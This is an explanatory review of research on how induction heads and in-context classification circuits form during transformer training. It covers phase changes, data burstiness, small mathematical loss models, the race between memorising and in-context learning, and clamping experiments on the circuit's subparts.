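# How Induction Heads and In-Context Classification Circuits Form During Training

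## What an induction head does and how its formation is studied

An induction head is a small component of a transformer, the kind of neural network behind today's language models. It finds an earlier occurrence of the current word in a text and makes the model more likely to predict the word that followed it. If a passage has mentioned "Mrs Dursley" twice, an induction head makes "Dursley" a more likely prediction after a third "Mrs". *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described these heads in an analysis of transformers with only one or two layers. A few months later, *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) reported that the heads appear abruptly, early in training, and that networks get better at using long texts in the same period. Researchers have since tried to work out why the change is so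 sudden, mostly by training very small networks on artificial tasks.

In-context learning (ICL) means answering from examples given in the input, without changing the network's weights, which are the numbers that training adjusts. Copying from earlier text is a simple case. In-weights learning (IWL) means answering from associations that training has stored in the weights. For example, a network uses its weights to complete "Paris is the capital of", but it has to use the context to repeat an invented surname from two paragraphs earlier.

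### The parts of a transformer that matter here

A transformer processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At every position it holds a vector, a list of numbers that initially represents the token there. Each layer adds its results to that vector, and the running sum is called the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues treat it as a communication channel that layers read from and write to, with enough dimensions to hold different pieces of information in separate subspaces.

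Attention heads move information from one position to another. From the residual stream at each position, a head computes three vectors: a query, a key and a value. The attention that position $i$ pays to position $j$ depends on how well the query at $i$ matches the key at $j$:

$$a_{ij} = \frac{e^{q_i \cdot k_j}}{\sum_{s \le i} e^{q_i \cdot k_s}}$$

The sum covers only positions up to $i$ because the network can't use later tokens. The head then averages the values using these weights, multiplies the average by an output matrix and adds the result to the residual stream at $i$. Queries and keys therefore determine where a head attends, while the value and output matrices determine what it copies, so a partly trained head can attend to the right position and still copy useless information.

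Most transformers also contain MLP layers, which process each position separately. Many studies of induction heads leave out the MLP layers between attention layers because attention-only networks are much easier to analyse.

### One sequence, step by step

*What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) uses the sequence A 0 B 1 A ? as an illustration. The letters are items, the digits are their labels, and the correct continuation is 0. An induction circuit produces this continuation using a previous-token head in an earlier layer and an induction head in a later one.

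1. At position 2, which holds the token 0, the previous-token head attends to position 1. It uses position alone, so it would do the same for any pair of tokens.
2. It writes the content of A into the residual stream at position 2, in a subspace separate from the one that holds 0. Position 2 now carries both "0" and "the token before me was A". Position 4 likewise carries "1" and a record of B.
3. At position 5, the induction head forms a query from the current token, A. It builds its keys from the records that the previous-token head wrote, so the key at position 2 represents A and the key at position 4 represents B. The query matches position 2, which receives most of the attention.
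4. The value at position 2 represents the token's own content. The head copies 0 into position 5, and the network's output stage turns that into a high probability for 0.

Elhage and colleagues call the shifted key the central trick. Without it, the final A would match the earlier A, one position too early. A single attention layer cannot perform the shift. A head's score for two positions depends only on what those positions hold, and position 2 holds no information about A until an earlier layer puts it there. The finished circuit works for any A and any 0, including pairs that never occurred together in training.

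A model can build an induction head in at least one other way. In GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, Olsson and colleagues saw signs of a mechanism in which the earlier head fetches the *position* of the previous A and the later head attends to the position after it. Research on how induction heads form has concentrated on the previous-token version.

### The phase change in language models

Olsson and colleagues defined induction heads by behaviour because researchers can't read the circuit directly off the weights of a large network. They fed each model a random sequence of tokens, repeated, and looked for heads that do both prefix matching and copying. In prefix matching, the head attends to the token that followed the current token's previous occurrence. In copying, the head's output makes the attended token more probable. Because the sequence is random, the model can't rely on ordinary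 knowledge of which words go together.

Olsson and colleagues followed 34 transformers through training, from one-layer networks up to a 40-layer model with 13 billion parameters. They measured in-context learning by how much better a model predicts the 500th token of a text than the 50th, which is a broader measure than answering from labelled examples. The gain stayed below 0.15 nats at first, rose to about 0.4 nats between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion training tokens, and hardly changed afterwards. (A gain of 0.4 nats means that the model gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th, as a geometric average.) Induction heads formed during the same period, and the training loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces, showed a visible bump. They called this event a phase change, and it did not occur in one-layer models.

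Because coincidence in time is weak evidence of cause, the team ran two kinds of intervention. First, they changed the architecture so that each key became a learned mixture of the current position's key and the previous one, $\sigma(\alpha)k_j + (1-\sigma(\alpha))k_{j-1}$, where $\sigma(\alpha)$ lies between 0 and 1. This "smeared key" builds the one-token shift into the architecture. One-layer models with smeared keys did acquire in-context learning, and models with two or more layers acquired it earlier than usual. Second, the team removed individual heads from trained small models and found that, in the attention-only models, induction heads accounted for almost all of the in-context gain.

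The evidence is weaker for large models. Olsson and colleagues did not test the effect of removing heads from them because of the cost, and they had only 14 or 15 snapshots of each. They rated the evidence that induction heads supply *most* in-context learning as strong and causal for small attention-only models, but as medium and correlational for large ones. They also noted that other heads that work in combination across layers may form in the same window and account for part of the gain. Models trained on the same dataset saw the same text in the same order, so their agreement on timing is weaker evidence than it appears.

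*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains a further limit of removing a head from a finished model. Removal can show that the model needs the head at that point in training, but not that the head's formation caused the ability to develop. The smeared-key experiment comes closer to showing causation because it changes the conditions under which the circuit forms.

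### What this left open

Training changes weights in small steps, so a sudden new ability needs explaining. The induction circuit seems hard to explain because a previous-token head presumably does little to reduce the loss if no later head reads its output, and an induction head has nothing to match until a previous-token head has written something. Olsson and colleagues did not establish which part comes first, or what drives its growth before the rest exists. Snapshots from training can show the order in which parts appear, but an earlier part does not necessarily cause a later one. Later work studies the problem with small mathematical models of training and by clamping, which means holding chosen activations or weights at set values while the rest of the network learns.

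Measurements in language models have meanwhile ruled out some simple answers. Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025), in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*, fitted a formula for the number of weight updates $U$ before induction heads emerge, given $S$ sequences per update and $C$ tokens per sequence:

$$U = \frac{e^{13.26}}{S^{0.37}\,C^{0.62}}$$

For 16 sequences of 1,024 tokens, the formula gives about 2,800 updates. Including model size did not significantly improve the prediction across models from 50 million to 7 billion parameters. Limited capacity in smaller models is therefore unlikely to determine when induction heads form, though the formula is only fitted to observed runs and does not explain the timing.

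The sudden formation of induction heads seems to come from the dynamics of learning inside the network rather than from a burst of special training text. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026) found that the samples with the most influence on induction heads were spread evenly over training, although the heads emerged sharply. The heads kept developing even when the experimenters masked 95% of the samples in a 100-step stretch of the transition.

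Induction heads also form early in newer models. Xu (2026), in *When Do Attention Circuits Form?*, examined three open models in the one-billion-parameter class and could identify two-thirds of the final induction heads within the first 0.3% to 2% of training. But the full set of induction heads at formation overlapped the final set by only about a third. Evidently, many of the heads can change while the level of in-context learning stays steady.

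### A classification task with two solutions

Language is an awkward place to study any of this, because a correct next word may come from the context, from memory or from both. Much of the research therefore uses a classification task in which experimenters control the overlap. The input is a row of $N$ item-label pairs and then a query item:

$$x_1, \ell_1, x_2, \ell_2, \ldots, x_N, \ell_N, x_q, ?$$

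The items come from $K$ classes, each with one of $L$ possible labels, and the network must give the label of the query $x_q$. In the version by Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022), in *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, the items are images of handwritten characters from Omniglot, a dataset of 1,623 characters with 20 drawings of each, and $N$ is 8. Reddy (2024), in *The Mechanistic Basis of Data Dependence and Abrupt Learning*, replaces the images with random vectors. Each class $k$ has a centre $\mu_k$, and an item of that class is

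$$x = \frac{\mu_k + \varepsilon\eta}{\sqrt{1+\varepsilon^2}}$$

where $\eta$ is random noise and $\varepsilon$ sets how much members of a class differ. Reddy usually sets $N = 8$ and $L = 32$, with $K$ in the hundreds or above.

In both versions a class keeps its label throughout training. Suppose character θ always has label 17, and a sequence contains the pair θ, 17 and ends with the query θ. The network can match the query to the earlier θ and copy 17, which is the induction circuit's job. It can also have memorised that θ means 17. Both methods give the same answer, so the training loss cannot reveal which one the network is using. Test sequences can:

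| Test | Contents of the sequence | Meaning of a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| New classes | Characters absent from training, with labels assigned at random | The network can answer from the context |
| Swapped labels | Familiar characters with different labels, such as θ with 5 | The network follows the context against its memory |
| No match in context | A familiar query whose class does not occur among the pairs | The network has stored the label in its weights |

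A network can beat random guessing among all $L$ labels by picking any label in the context, without having matched anything. Chan and colleagues therefore put two new classes in the context and compared the network's scores for those two labels only, so that such a network gets 50%, which is chance. Singh and colleagues went further and randomly reassigned labels in every *training* sequence, which made memorising the labels useless, so that they could study the induction circuit by itself.

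### Data that favour in-context learning

Chan and colleagues used the task to study which properties of training data lead a 12-layer transformer to answer from context. One was burstiness, which means that an item tends to recur within a short stretch, as a name does in a news story. In their bursty sequences, the query's class appeared three times among the eight pairs. A second class also appeared three times, so that the network could not succeed by giving the most common label. The larger the share of bursty sequences in training, the more the network relied on context and the less it stored in its weights. Reddy instead varies the number of occurrences per sequence, and we use "burstiness" here for that count.

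Raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 had a similar effect. This was partly because each class then appeared less often, but the network with 1,600 classes had memorised less even after the same number of exposures per class. Variation within a class also helped in-context learning, which surprised the experimenters. They compared a single fixed image per class, the same image with added noise, and all 20 drawings. More variation made classification harder, but it hampered memorising more than matching, so in-context learning tended to improve.

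Class frequency had a less straightforward effect. In most of these experiments every class was equally common, and networks that were good at one kind of learning were poor at the other. Words in natural language roughly follow a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank $x$ occurs with probability proportional to $1/x^{\alpha}$. As Chan and colleagues increased $\alpha$ from zero, in-context learning fell and memory for the ten most common classes improved. Near $\alpha = 1$, roughly the value for natural languages, the same network did well at both. Memorising helped with the common classes, and the long tail of rare ones presumably kept the context useful. The best value may well differ under other training conditions.

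These experiments measured answers and did not look for induction heads. Reddy found the same dependencies in a network with two attention layers, one head in each, and a small classifier on top, where an induction head performs the in-context learning. But Reddy's network always ended up answering from its weights if any training sequences were non-bursty, because context alone could not then answer every query. Chan and colleagues obtained strong in-context learning with a tenth of the sequences non-bursty. They also saw some networks rely more on their weights as training went on, so the disagreement may depend partly on when in training one measures.

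Aoyama and colleagues adapted burstiness to next-word prediction by splitting it into frequency and reliability. Frequency is how often a token A that has already appeared with some B after it appears again, and reliability is how often B then follows. Induction heads failed to form when either was too low, and reliability mattered more than twice as much as frequency. A Zipfian distribution made a difference only near the boundary between heads forming and failing to form. When A recurred at 10% of positions and B followed 30% of the time, heads formed only in the artificial language with a Zipfian vocabulary whose words fell into categories.

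## Why learning stalls and then jumps: small mathematical models

Each half of an induction circuit seems to be of little use without the other, so it isn't obvious how training gets started. Small mathematical models suggest that training first changes a third component, the output stage, which turns the attention heads' output into a prediction. This stage can improve predictions a little even while attention is spread evenly over the context. As it strengthens, better attention starts to reduce the loss. Three numbers describe most of the process: previous-token strength $p$ in the first layer, match strength $m$ in the second, and read-out strength $r$ at the output.

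### Guessing among the labels

Reddy trained the two-layer network on the classification task with the usual $N = 8$ and $L = 32$. Each sequence started at a random position, which favours rules such as "attend to the previous token" over rules about fixed positions. The classifier on top of the attention layers was a three-layer MLP. Reddy mixed in training sequences with new classes and random labels to make the in-context solution appear quickly.

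Accuracy on new classes crept up while the attention patterns still looked shapeless, and then jumped to 100%. Reddy followed four progress measures through this:

- the attention that tokens pay to the previous token in layer 1
- the attention that the query pays to the correct label in layer 2
- the total attention that the query pays to all $N$ labels
- the probability that the network predicts a label that occurs in the context

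The last two rose during the slow phase, and the first two rose only at the jump. So the network first learns to guess among the eight labels in its context, which raises accuracy from 1/32 to 1/8, and the induction circuit forms afterwards. These stages looked nearly the same in all six runs.

The guessing comes before the circuit forms but does not trigger it. Reddy replaced the two attention layers with three parameters: $p$, $m$ and a general preference for attending to labels. This reduced model, with the MLP still on top, jumped in the same way. It also jumped with the preference fixed at zero, so the circuit can form without extra attention to labels. The remaining two-parameter head reproduced all the effects of burstiness, number of classes, within-class variation and class frequency that Reddy had found in the full network.

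Reddy then removed the benefit of guessing by setting $L = N = 8$, with every label occurring once in every sequence. Only two of six runs of the reduced model found the in-context solution, while the other four moved slowly towards a worse one. Six runs is a small sample, but the full network also found the in-context solution reliably when $L > N$ and unreliably when $L = N$.

### The loss in three numbers

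To explain this, Reddy replaced the MLP too, with the single number $r$. It measures how much more strongly the output weights for a label respond to that label's own vector than to another label's. The loss is then

$$\text{loss} = \log\left(1 + (N-1)e^{-z} + (L-N)e^{-z'}\right)$$

$$z = r\,\frac{e^y - 1}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad z' = r\,\frac{e^y}{e^y + 2N}, \qquad y = m\,\frac{e^p}{e^p + N}$$

The fraction in $y$ is the attention from the correct label's position to the item before it. Multiplying this fraction by $m$ gives the query's match score for that position. The query's attention to the correct label is $e^y/(e^y+2N)$, and its attention to each of the other $2N$ tokens is $1/(e^y+2N)$. The correct label's lead is $z$ over another label in the context and $z'$ over a label outside it. The formula leaves out the noise from the items' own vectors. It also uses $N$ as the number of competing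 tokens in layer 1 for every label, although the real number depends on the label's position.

For $L = 32$ and $N = 8$ it gives these values:

| $p$ | $m$ | $r$ | Attention to the correct label | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 5.9% | 3.47 |
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 5.9% | 3.06 |
| 0 | 0 | 100 | 5.9% | 2.09 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | 5.9% | 3.06 |
| 0 | 10 | 10 | 16% | 2.11 |
| 10 | 10 | 10 | 99.9% | 0.001 |

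The loss starts at $\log 32 \approx 3.47$. Raising $r$ alone rules out the 24 absent labels, so the loss tends to the plateau at $\log 8 \approx 2.08$. A previous-token head without matching does not lower the loss, as the fourth row shows. When all three numbers are large, the loss is close to zero.

Training follows the gradient, so what matters at the start is how the loss responds to a small change in each number. For $r$ this is

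$$\frac{\partial\,\text{loss}}{\partial r} = -\frac{L-N}{L(2N+1)}$$

or about $-0.044$ in the example. The gradients on $m$ and $p$ are zero, because $r$ multiplies everything they do. Once $r$ has grown, $m$ has a gradient proportional to $r$, and once $m$ has grown, so does $p$. Both attention strengths sit inside exponentials, so their growth speeds itself up, and the loss falls off what Reddy calls a cliff. Small steps in the weights can produce a jump in this way without any change in the data.

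When $L = N$, the gradient on $r$ also vanishes, and the starting point becomes a saddle. Near it, the loss falls in proportion to the product $rm$, so it falls if $r$ and $m$ both become positive or both become negative. In the negative case, the query attends less to the matching position than to the others, and the read-out lowers the scores of the labels it attends to. Random differences at the start determine which way a run goes, which fits the two-out-of-six result.

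The slow phase may not be necessary in every network. Reddy points out that many language models use the same vectors for input and output tokens (weight tying), which could make $r$ positive from the start.

### Why training stays in a few dimensions

Reddy chose $p$, $m$ and $r$ by hand to describe a finished induction head. In *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning*, Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) proved that gradient descent in a similar network varies only a few such numbers. Their network has two attention-only layers, a linear output and $28D^2$ weights, where $D$ is the length of an item vector. Each layer appends its output to the running vector instead of adding it, which keeps different kinds of information separate. With $D = 16$ there are 7,168 weights, but during training they vary in only 19 dimensions.

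The proof uses symmetry. Items, labels and position vectors are random and have no preferred direction, so rotating all the items together leaves the distribution of training data unchanged. The average gradient must therefore be unchanged by every such rotation too. A square block of weights with that property can only be a multiple of the identity matrix, so one number describes it. Blocks that handle positions can have a second number, for the fixed link between an item's position vector and its label's. In total, the first layer has 3 such numbers, the second has 12 and the output has 4. Weights that start at zero already have this form, and the gradient has it whenever the weights do, so the weights keep it throughout training.

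This needs zero initialisation, rotation-symmetric data, and gradients averaged over the whole data distribution. Real training has none of these exactly, but weights from ordinary training with random batches were close to the predicted form. Only three of the 19 numbers, those corresponding to $p$, $m$ and $r$, grew large. When the team allowed only these three to change, the head formed in much the same way, and slightly faster.

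In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) extended the argument to deeper networks with several heads per layer and to a broad class of tasks. They proved that training which starts in the small space stays there. In experiments, training that starts elsewhere moves towards that space, but this has not yet been proved.

### Read-out, then matching, then the previous token

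With further assumptions, Muşat and colleagues also proved the order in which the three numbers emerge, where a number emerges when it first exceeds 1/2. They assumed that only $p$, $m$ and $r$ can change, all starting from zero, that the inputs are orthonormal (of length one and at right angles to each other), and that the query always matches the last pair. The network still can't simply learn to look at the last pair, because the position vectors are new in every sequence. Under these conditions, $r$ emerges first, in time proportional to $N$, followed by $m$ and then $p$, both in time of order $N^2$.

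For large $N$, and before the circuit has formed, their equations are approximately

$$\frac{dr}{dt} \approx \frac{1-r}{N}, \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} \approx \frac{r\,e^p}{2N^2}, \qquad \frac{dp}{dt} \approx m\,\frac{dm}{dt}$$

The read-out can start learning because untrained attention returns the average of all the items and labels in the context. The correct label is one of these $2N$ vectors, so predicting a fraction of the average is better than predicting zero. The advantage shrinks as $1/N$.

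Matching then starts from a very weak signal. Since the first layer attends evenly, the correct label's position holds only about $1/(2N)$ of the item before it. The second layer also attends evenly, so raising the score of one position among $2N$ barely changes the output. These two effects multiply, so the signal scales as $1/N^2$.

The previous-token head's growth depends on $m$, and while $m$ is small the head grows more slowly than $m$ does. The last equation gives $p \approx m^2/2$, so $p$ is only about 1/8 when $m$ reaches 1/2. From then on, $m$ and $p$ each speed up the other's growth.

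This order partly answers the question that Olsson and colleagues left open, but only for networks that start from zero. Training can begin because evenly spread attention already contains a trace of the previous token. Clamping experiments, such as those of Singh and colleagues, test more directly which parts depend on which.

### The race against memorising

In Muşat and colleagues' task every sequence has new labels, so there is nothing to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, studied what happens when memorising is possible. They used one attention layer followed by an MLP, $N = 100$ pairs, and $K$ items with fixed labels of $+1$ or $-1$. Each token contains an item joined to its label, so the query can find the matching item and read the label from the same position without a previous-token head.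 The model therefore covers only the matching and readout steps of an induction circuit.

The network memorised when $K$ was well below about 10,000 and learned to use the context when $K$ was well above it. A natural explanation is that it ran out of room to memorise. Nguyen and Reddy argue instead that the outcome depends on speed. They assume that the MLP judges the query item by itself, that the attention head judges the context, and that the network adds the two results. Early in training this gives

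$$\frac{dr}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\left(e^m - c_2 r\right), \qquad \frac{dm}{dt} = \frac{c_1}{N}\,r\,e^m$$

Here $c_1$ is the average probability that the MLP alone gives to the wrong label. It starts near 1/2 and falls as the MLP memorises. The other coefficient, $c_2$, stays between 0 and 1. Memorising thus slows the learning of the in-context solution by leaving less error to correct. The in-context solution has almost no effect on memorising until it appears.

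If the MLP memorises nothing, the in-context solution takes a time of

$$t_{\text{ICL}} \approx N\sqrt{2\pi}\,e^{-m_0}$$

where $m_0$ is the small initial value of $m$ (and $r$ starts at zero). Because of the exponential, modest differences between random starting weights produce a long tail of late learners. Nguyen and Reddy found such a tail, and a median time linear in $N$, over about 100 runs for each $N$.

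If the MLP can memorise the items, the transformer learns to use the context only if $t_{\text{ICL}}$ is shorter than the time the MLP needs to do so. They trained MLPs alone and found that this time grows as $K^{0.7}$. Setting the two times equal gives a threshold value of $K$ that grows as $N^{1/0.7}$, or $N^{1.43}$. In the transformer, they measured an exponent of 1.41. This is a demanding test, since the 0.7 came from networks without attention. The MLPs could also memorise 10,000 items almost perfectly, so capacity did not set the threshold here, though it might in a smaller network.

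Near the threshold, chance determines whether a network learns the in-context solution. In about 250 runs at $K = 9{,}666$, most networks either acquired it fairly early or did not acquire it at all. A run that is a little slow to learn it loses more of its gradient to memorising, which slows it further.

Nguyen and Reddy ran a counterpart to Reddy's $L = N$ experiment. With randomly drawn labels, the query's label is slightly more likely to be the one that is more common in the context, and this weak cue pushes $r$ upwards at the start. They removed the cue by putting exactly $N/2$ of each label in every context. The starting point then became a saddle, and many runs never found the in-context solution. In both tasks, a poor strategy that uses the context makes the good one much easier to reach.

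### Why the ability can fade

Memorising slows down by a factor of about $e^{-r}$ once the in-context solution works, but it doesn't stop. Nguyen and Reddy use this to explain transience. Regularisation, a standard penalty on large weights, pulls $r$ down, and the remaining errors push it up. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ on $r$, the two balance when

$$r\,e^r = \frac{c_3}{\lambda}$$

where $c_3$ measures how much the MLP has still to memorise. As $c_3$ shrinks towards $\lambda$, $r$ falls to about 1 and in-context learning fades. Without the penalty, $r$ keeps growing and the ability stays.

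Nguyen and Reddy's small network reproduced transience only when the penalty on the attention head was heavier than the penalty on the MLP. This shows one way in-context learning can disappear, but not that large networks lose it for this reason. Nguyen and Reddy acknowledge that one penalty may affect both solutions at once in large networks.

### The same race with a real induction head

*Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (Gibson, Cui and Reddy, 2026) tested the idea of a race in a two-layer transformer that does form induction heads. The data came from $K$ Markov chains, random processes in which the next state depends only on the current one. The network could learn to recognise which chain had produced a sequence, or use an induction head to average over the states that had followed earlier occurrences of the current state. Above $K \approx 94$, the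 network learned the induction-head solution, and runs near that value again split into two groups.

Two interventions support the explanation based on learning speed. Slowing only the learning of previous-token attention, without changing the architecture, roughly doubled the threshold. Telling the network which chain it was seeing, which speeds up memorising, raised the threshold about tenfold. Capacity seems to matter at a second threshold, near $K = 7{,}000$. Below it, networks that had formed induction heads eventually switched to memorising. Gibson and colleagues expect that networks above it never will.

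### How formation time depends on context length

The three theories give different answers:

| Theory | Input | Time to form |
|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and Reddy | Item and label in one token | $N$ |
| Muşat and colleagues | Item and label in separate tokens, one match | $N^2$ |
| Gibson and colleagues | Chain of $N$ single states, many matches | $N/\log N$ |

The difference between the first two comes from the input format. Once $r$ is close to 1, Muşat and colleagues' equations for $m$ and $p$ have the same form as Nguyen and Reddy's early equations for $r$ and $m$, with $N^2$ in place of $N$. When a token contains both item and label, the only dilution comes from the layer that does the matching, whereas separate tokens add dilution from an untrained previous-token head. Nguyen and Reddy also measured linear growth in a two-layer transformer, but they don't mention a different input format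 for it. If its tokens also combined item and label, the transformer didn't need a previous-token head, and its linear growth doesn't conflict with the quadratic result.

However, separate tokens do not always lead to quadratic growth. In a Markov chain with ten states, the current state has usually occurred many times, and the number of matches grows with the length of the sequence. This removes the second layer's dilution. The first layer's dilution is also milder on average because early positions have few tokens to attend to, which produces the logarithm. If the network learns from its predictions at every position rather than only the last, the estimate falls further, to about $2N/(\log N)^2$. Gibson and colleagues confirmed these scalings for plain gradient descent with a simple encoding of position, but results with more elaborate optimisers and encodings did not follow them.

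In language models, doubling the context length reduces the number of updates before induction heads emerge by about 35%, according to Aoyama and colleagues' formula, although the model reads about 30% more tokens before that point. In the classification tasks, a longer context only adds distractors to a single prediction. Longer text also provides more predictions per update and more repeated words, which presumably outweighs the effect of the added distractors.

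## How the parts of the circuit depend on one another during training

A part of the circuit may appear late in training because it is hard to learn, or because it gets no useful gradient until another part works. Experimenters can distinguish these explanations by clamping, which means supplying one part in finished form from the first training step. If the rest of the circuit then learns without a plateau, the lack of that part caused the delay in ordinary training.

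### How clamping works

Singh and colleagues based their method on optogenetics, a neuroscience technique that uses light to switch chosen neurons on or off. Their software overwrites chosen activations at every training step, and gradient descent updates the weights that still affect the output.

Progress measures, such as those Reddy followed, come from snapshots of an ordinary training run and can mislead even when the experimenter intervenes on each snapshot. Singh and colleagues trained a network normally, made matching perfect in every snapshot, and measured the loss. The loss still dropped suddenly, as if copying formed abruptly. But when they kept matching perfect throughout training, copying improved smoothly from the start. In the ordinary run, copying had presumably received little useful gradient until matching worked.

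The researchers clamped activations because fixing weights gave inconsistent results. Networks with different random starting weights store the same information in different directions of the residual stream, and layer 2 has to learn where to read it. Layer 2 learned much faster with fully trained layer-1 weights from a network with the same starting weights than with those from a network with different starting weights.

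The task had $K = 50$ characters with one drawing each, $L = 5$ labels and $N = 2$ pairs in the context. The network had two attention-only layers with eight heads each. Its accuracy first plateaued at 50%, compared with 20% for guessing among all five labels. During this plateau, it gave the two labels in the context about equal probability. Accuracy then jumped to 99.99%, and the network generalised to new characters and new combinations of labels.

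### Several heads do the same job

All eight heads in layer 2 became induction heads to some degree. The strongest solved about 98% of sequences on its own, and the other seven together also solved about 98% without it. Removing any one of those seven made almost no difference, so someone who only removed single heads would wrongly conclude that the seven do nothing. Switching the heads on one after another lowered the loss each time. Xu observed that language models keep their in-context ability while individual induction heads appear and disappear, and similar redundancy might help explain this.

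Singh and colleagues trained the network eight times, each time with a different head as the only one active in layer 2. Every version learned the task, but later than the full network did, so the extra heads made training faster. The head that learned fastest alone also became the strongest in the full network. But the second head to emerge in the full network was the third slowest alone, so the heads must affect one another's learning.

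Later heads may learn to correct the first head's mistakes, but the evidence is mixed. Some later heads were better at copying the labels the strongest head copied badly. But the other heads tended to do worse than usual on the sequences the strongest head got wrong, which suggests those sequences were simply harder.

The connections between the layers were many-to-many. Three heads in layer 1 attended to the previous token. One of them could support three different induction heads, and the strongest induction head could use any of the three. The other five layer-1 heads affected what layer 2 copied. Removing their output while keeping layer 2's attention unchanged reduced accuracy to 34%, so the induction heads in this network copied some information that did not come from the label's own position.

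### Three parts that can learn smoothly

To find out which parts cause the plateau, Singh and colleagues kept only the strongest head in layer 2 and clamped different parts of its circuit:

| Clamped in finished form | Still to learn | Loss during training |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | The whole circuit | Plateau, then a drop over about 200,000 iterations |
| Previous-token attention | Everything else | Nearly the same shape |
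| All of layer 1's job | Matching and copying in layer 2 | A much sharper drop, over about 75,000 iterations |
| Layer 1's job and matching | Copying | Smooth exponential fall |
| Copying | Layer 1's job and matching | Short plateau, then a drop over about 50,000 iterations |
| Layer 1's job and copying | Matching | Close to an exponential fall |

The results suggest three subcircuits: layer 1, matching and copying. Layer 1 attends to the previous token and writes its content into the current position. The model learns either copying or matching fairly smoothly when the other two subcircuits are in place, but the loss still drops suddenly when the model has to learn matching together with either copying or layer 1's job. Earlier explanations had concentrated on layer 1 and matching, and treated copying as easy.

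The three subcircuits correspond roughly to $p$, $m$ and $r$, the numbers that Muşat and colleagues later found growing in their network. But Muşat and colleagues' model has the writing of the previous token's content built in, while Singh and colleagues' network had to learn it. This may be one reason why perfect previous-token attention made so little difference. Another may be that the context was very short, so even an untrained head that spreads its attention evenly gives the previous token half of its attention at the first label and a quarter at the second.

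The clamps simplified the task in other ways. The layer-1 clamp presented the previous token's content apart from the current token's, so layer 2 did not have to separate them. The copying clamp ruled out the three labels absent from the context, which removed the stage in which the network learns to guess among the labels present. The durations in the table therefore don't measure exactly how long each part takes in an ordinary run.

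In another experiment, the team clamped the head to attend only to the *wrong* label. The network still learned the task smoothly, by copying both labels from the context and subtracting the wrong one. The team sometimes saw such "anti-induction" heads form without clamping when $L = N = 2$. This fits Reddy's analysis, in which a network with $L = N$ can start to reduce its loss by making $m$ and $r$ both negative.

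### Why three parts wait for one another

Singh and colleagues illustrated the mechanism with a toy model in which three vectors must multiply to a target. A version with single numbers shows the same effect:

$$\text{loss} = \tfrac{1}{2}(1-abc)^2$$

Gradient descent increases $a$ at the rate $(1-abc)\,bc$. At $a = b = c = 0.1$, this is $0.999 \times 0.01$, or about 0.01. If $b$ and $c$ are clamped at 1, the rate at $a = 0.1$ is 0.9, about 90 times as high. $a$ then approaches 1 exponentially.

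If each free number starts at 0.1, the product $abc$ takes about 9.1 units of time to reach 1/2 when all three are trained. It takes 2.3 units with one number clamped at 1, and 0.6 with two clamped. If all three start at exactly zero, their gradients are all zero. Increasing all three by a small $\varepsilon$ then lowers the loss by only about $\varepsilon^3$, compared with $\varepsilon^2$ if one is clamped, so each additional part makes the plateau harder to leave.

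The toy model treats the three parts alike, so, unlike Reddy's formula, it can't explain why $r$ starts to grow before $m$ and $p$ when $L > N$.

### Different data slow different parts

Increasing either the number of classes or the number of labels delayed the phase change. Singh and colleagues traced the delays to different causes by clamping two subcircuits at a time. More classes slowed matching but not copying, probably because the head had to tell more items apart, while more labels slowed copying but not matching. When they clamped only layer 1, both changes caused a delay and the difference was no longer clear.

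This is consistent with Chan and colleagues' finding that more classes favour in-context learning. In their task, more classes also made memorising harder. Singh and colleagues' task left nothing to memorise, so more classes only made matching harder.

Changing the training data can also control induction heads in language models. In *Patterning* (2026), giving selected tokens more weight during training made induction heads form sooner and match more strongly, while suppressing those tokens almost entirely prevented the heads from forming. Unlike clamping, this reweighting does not isolate one part of the circuit.

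### A hybrid of context and memory

Singh and colleagues' first task allowed only in-context learning. In a later study, *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025), the network could either use the labels in the context or memorize them, because each class had a permanent label. There were 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. The context contained two drawing-label pairs, one of them from the query's class. The network again had two attention-only layers.

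In-context learning appeared and later faded. A hybrid called context-constrained in-weights learning replaced it, instead of ordinary memorising. The network had memorised which label belonged to the query, but could give that label only if it appeared somewhere in the context.

Suppose the character θ has label 17 throughout training, and a test sequence pairs θ with label 5 and another character with label 17. When the query is θ, in-context learning gives 5 and the hybrid gives 17. The hybrid fails if 17 is missing from the context.

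At the end of training, the network chose correctly between the two labels in 98.7% of sequences where the right label appeared beside the wrong character. When the right label was absent, a network trained for much longer reached only 0.08% accuracy over all 12,800 labels. A network that uses the hybrid therefore fails both the new-class test and the test with no match in the context, even though it has learned the training task.

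The hybrid needs only one layer of attention, in which a head attends from the query to the label that usually goes with it and copies that label. But in the two-layer network, the hybrid used both layers because of what the network had learned before.

### One layer changes its role and the other stays

Singh and colleagues swapped weights between snapshots of the same run. When they gave earlier snapshots the final weights of layer 2 and the output stage, the snapshots behaved almost as before, except during the initial plateau. When they froze layer 1 at a given point in training, the network's behaviour hardly changed after that. The shift to the hybrid therefore happened mainly in layer 1, where heads switched from attending to the previous token to attending to the current one.

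During in-context learning, the position that holds the label 17 also carries a record of the θ before it, which the query can match. The team thinks that in the hybrid, layer 1 turns the label itself into something that resembles a typical θ, so layer 2 could keep matching and copying as before. They could not verify this directly, but it would explain why layer 2 can work in both strategies.

Sharing layer 2 also seems to help in-context learning emerge. When the team reassigned labels in every sequence, so that only in-context learning could work, a network trained from scratch had trouble leaving its plateau. It learned quickly once they clamped layer 2 and the output stage to weights from the end of the ordinary run. But that run had included a period of in-context learning, which might be why those weights helped.

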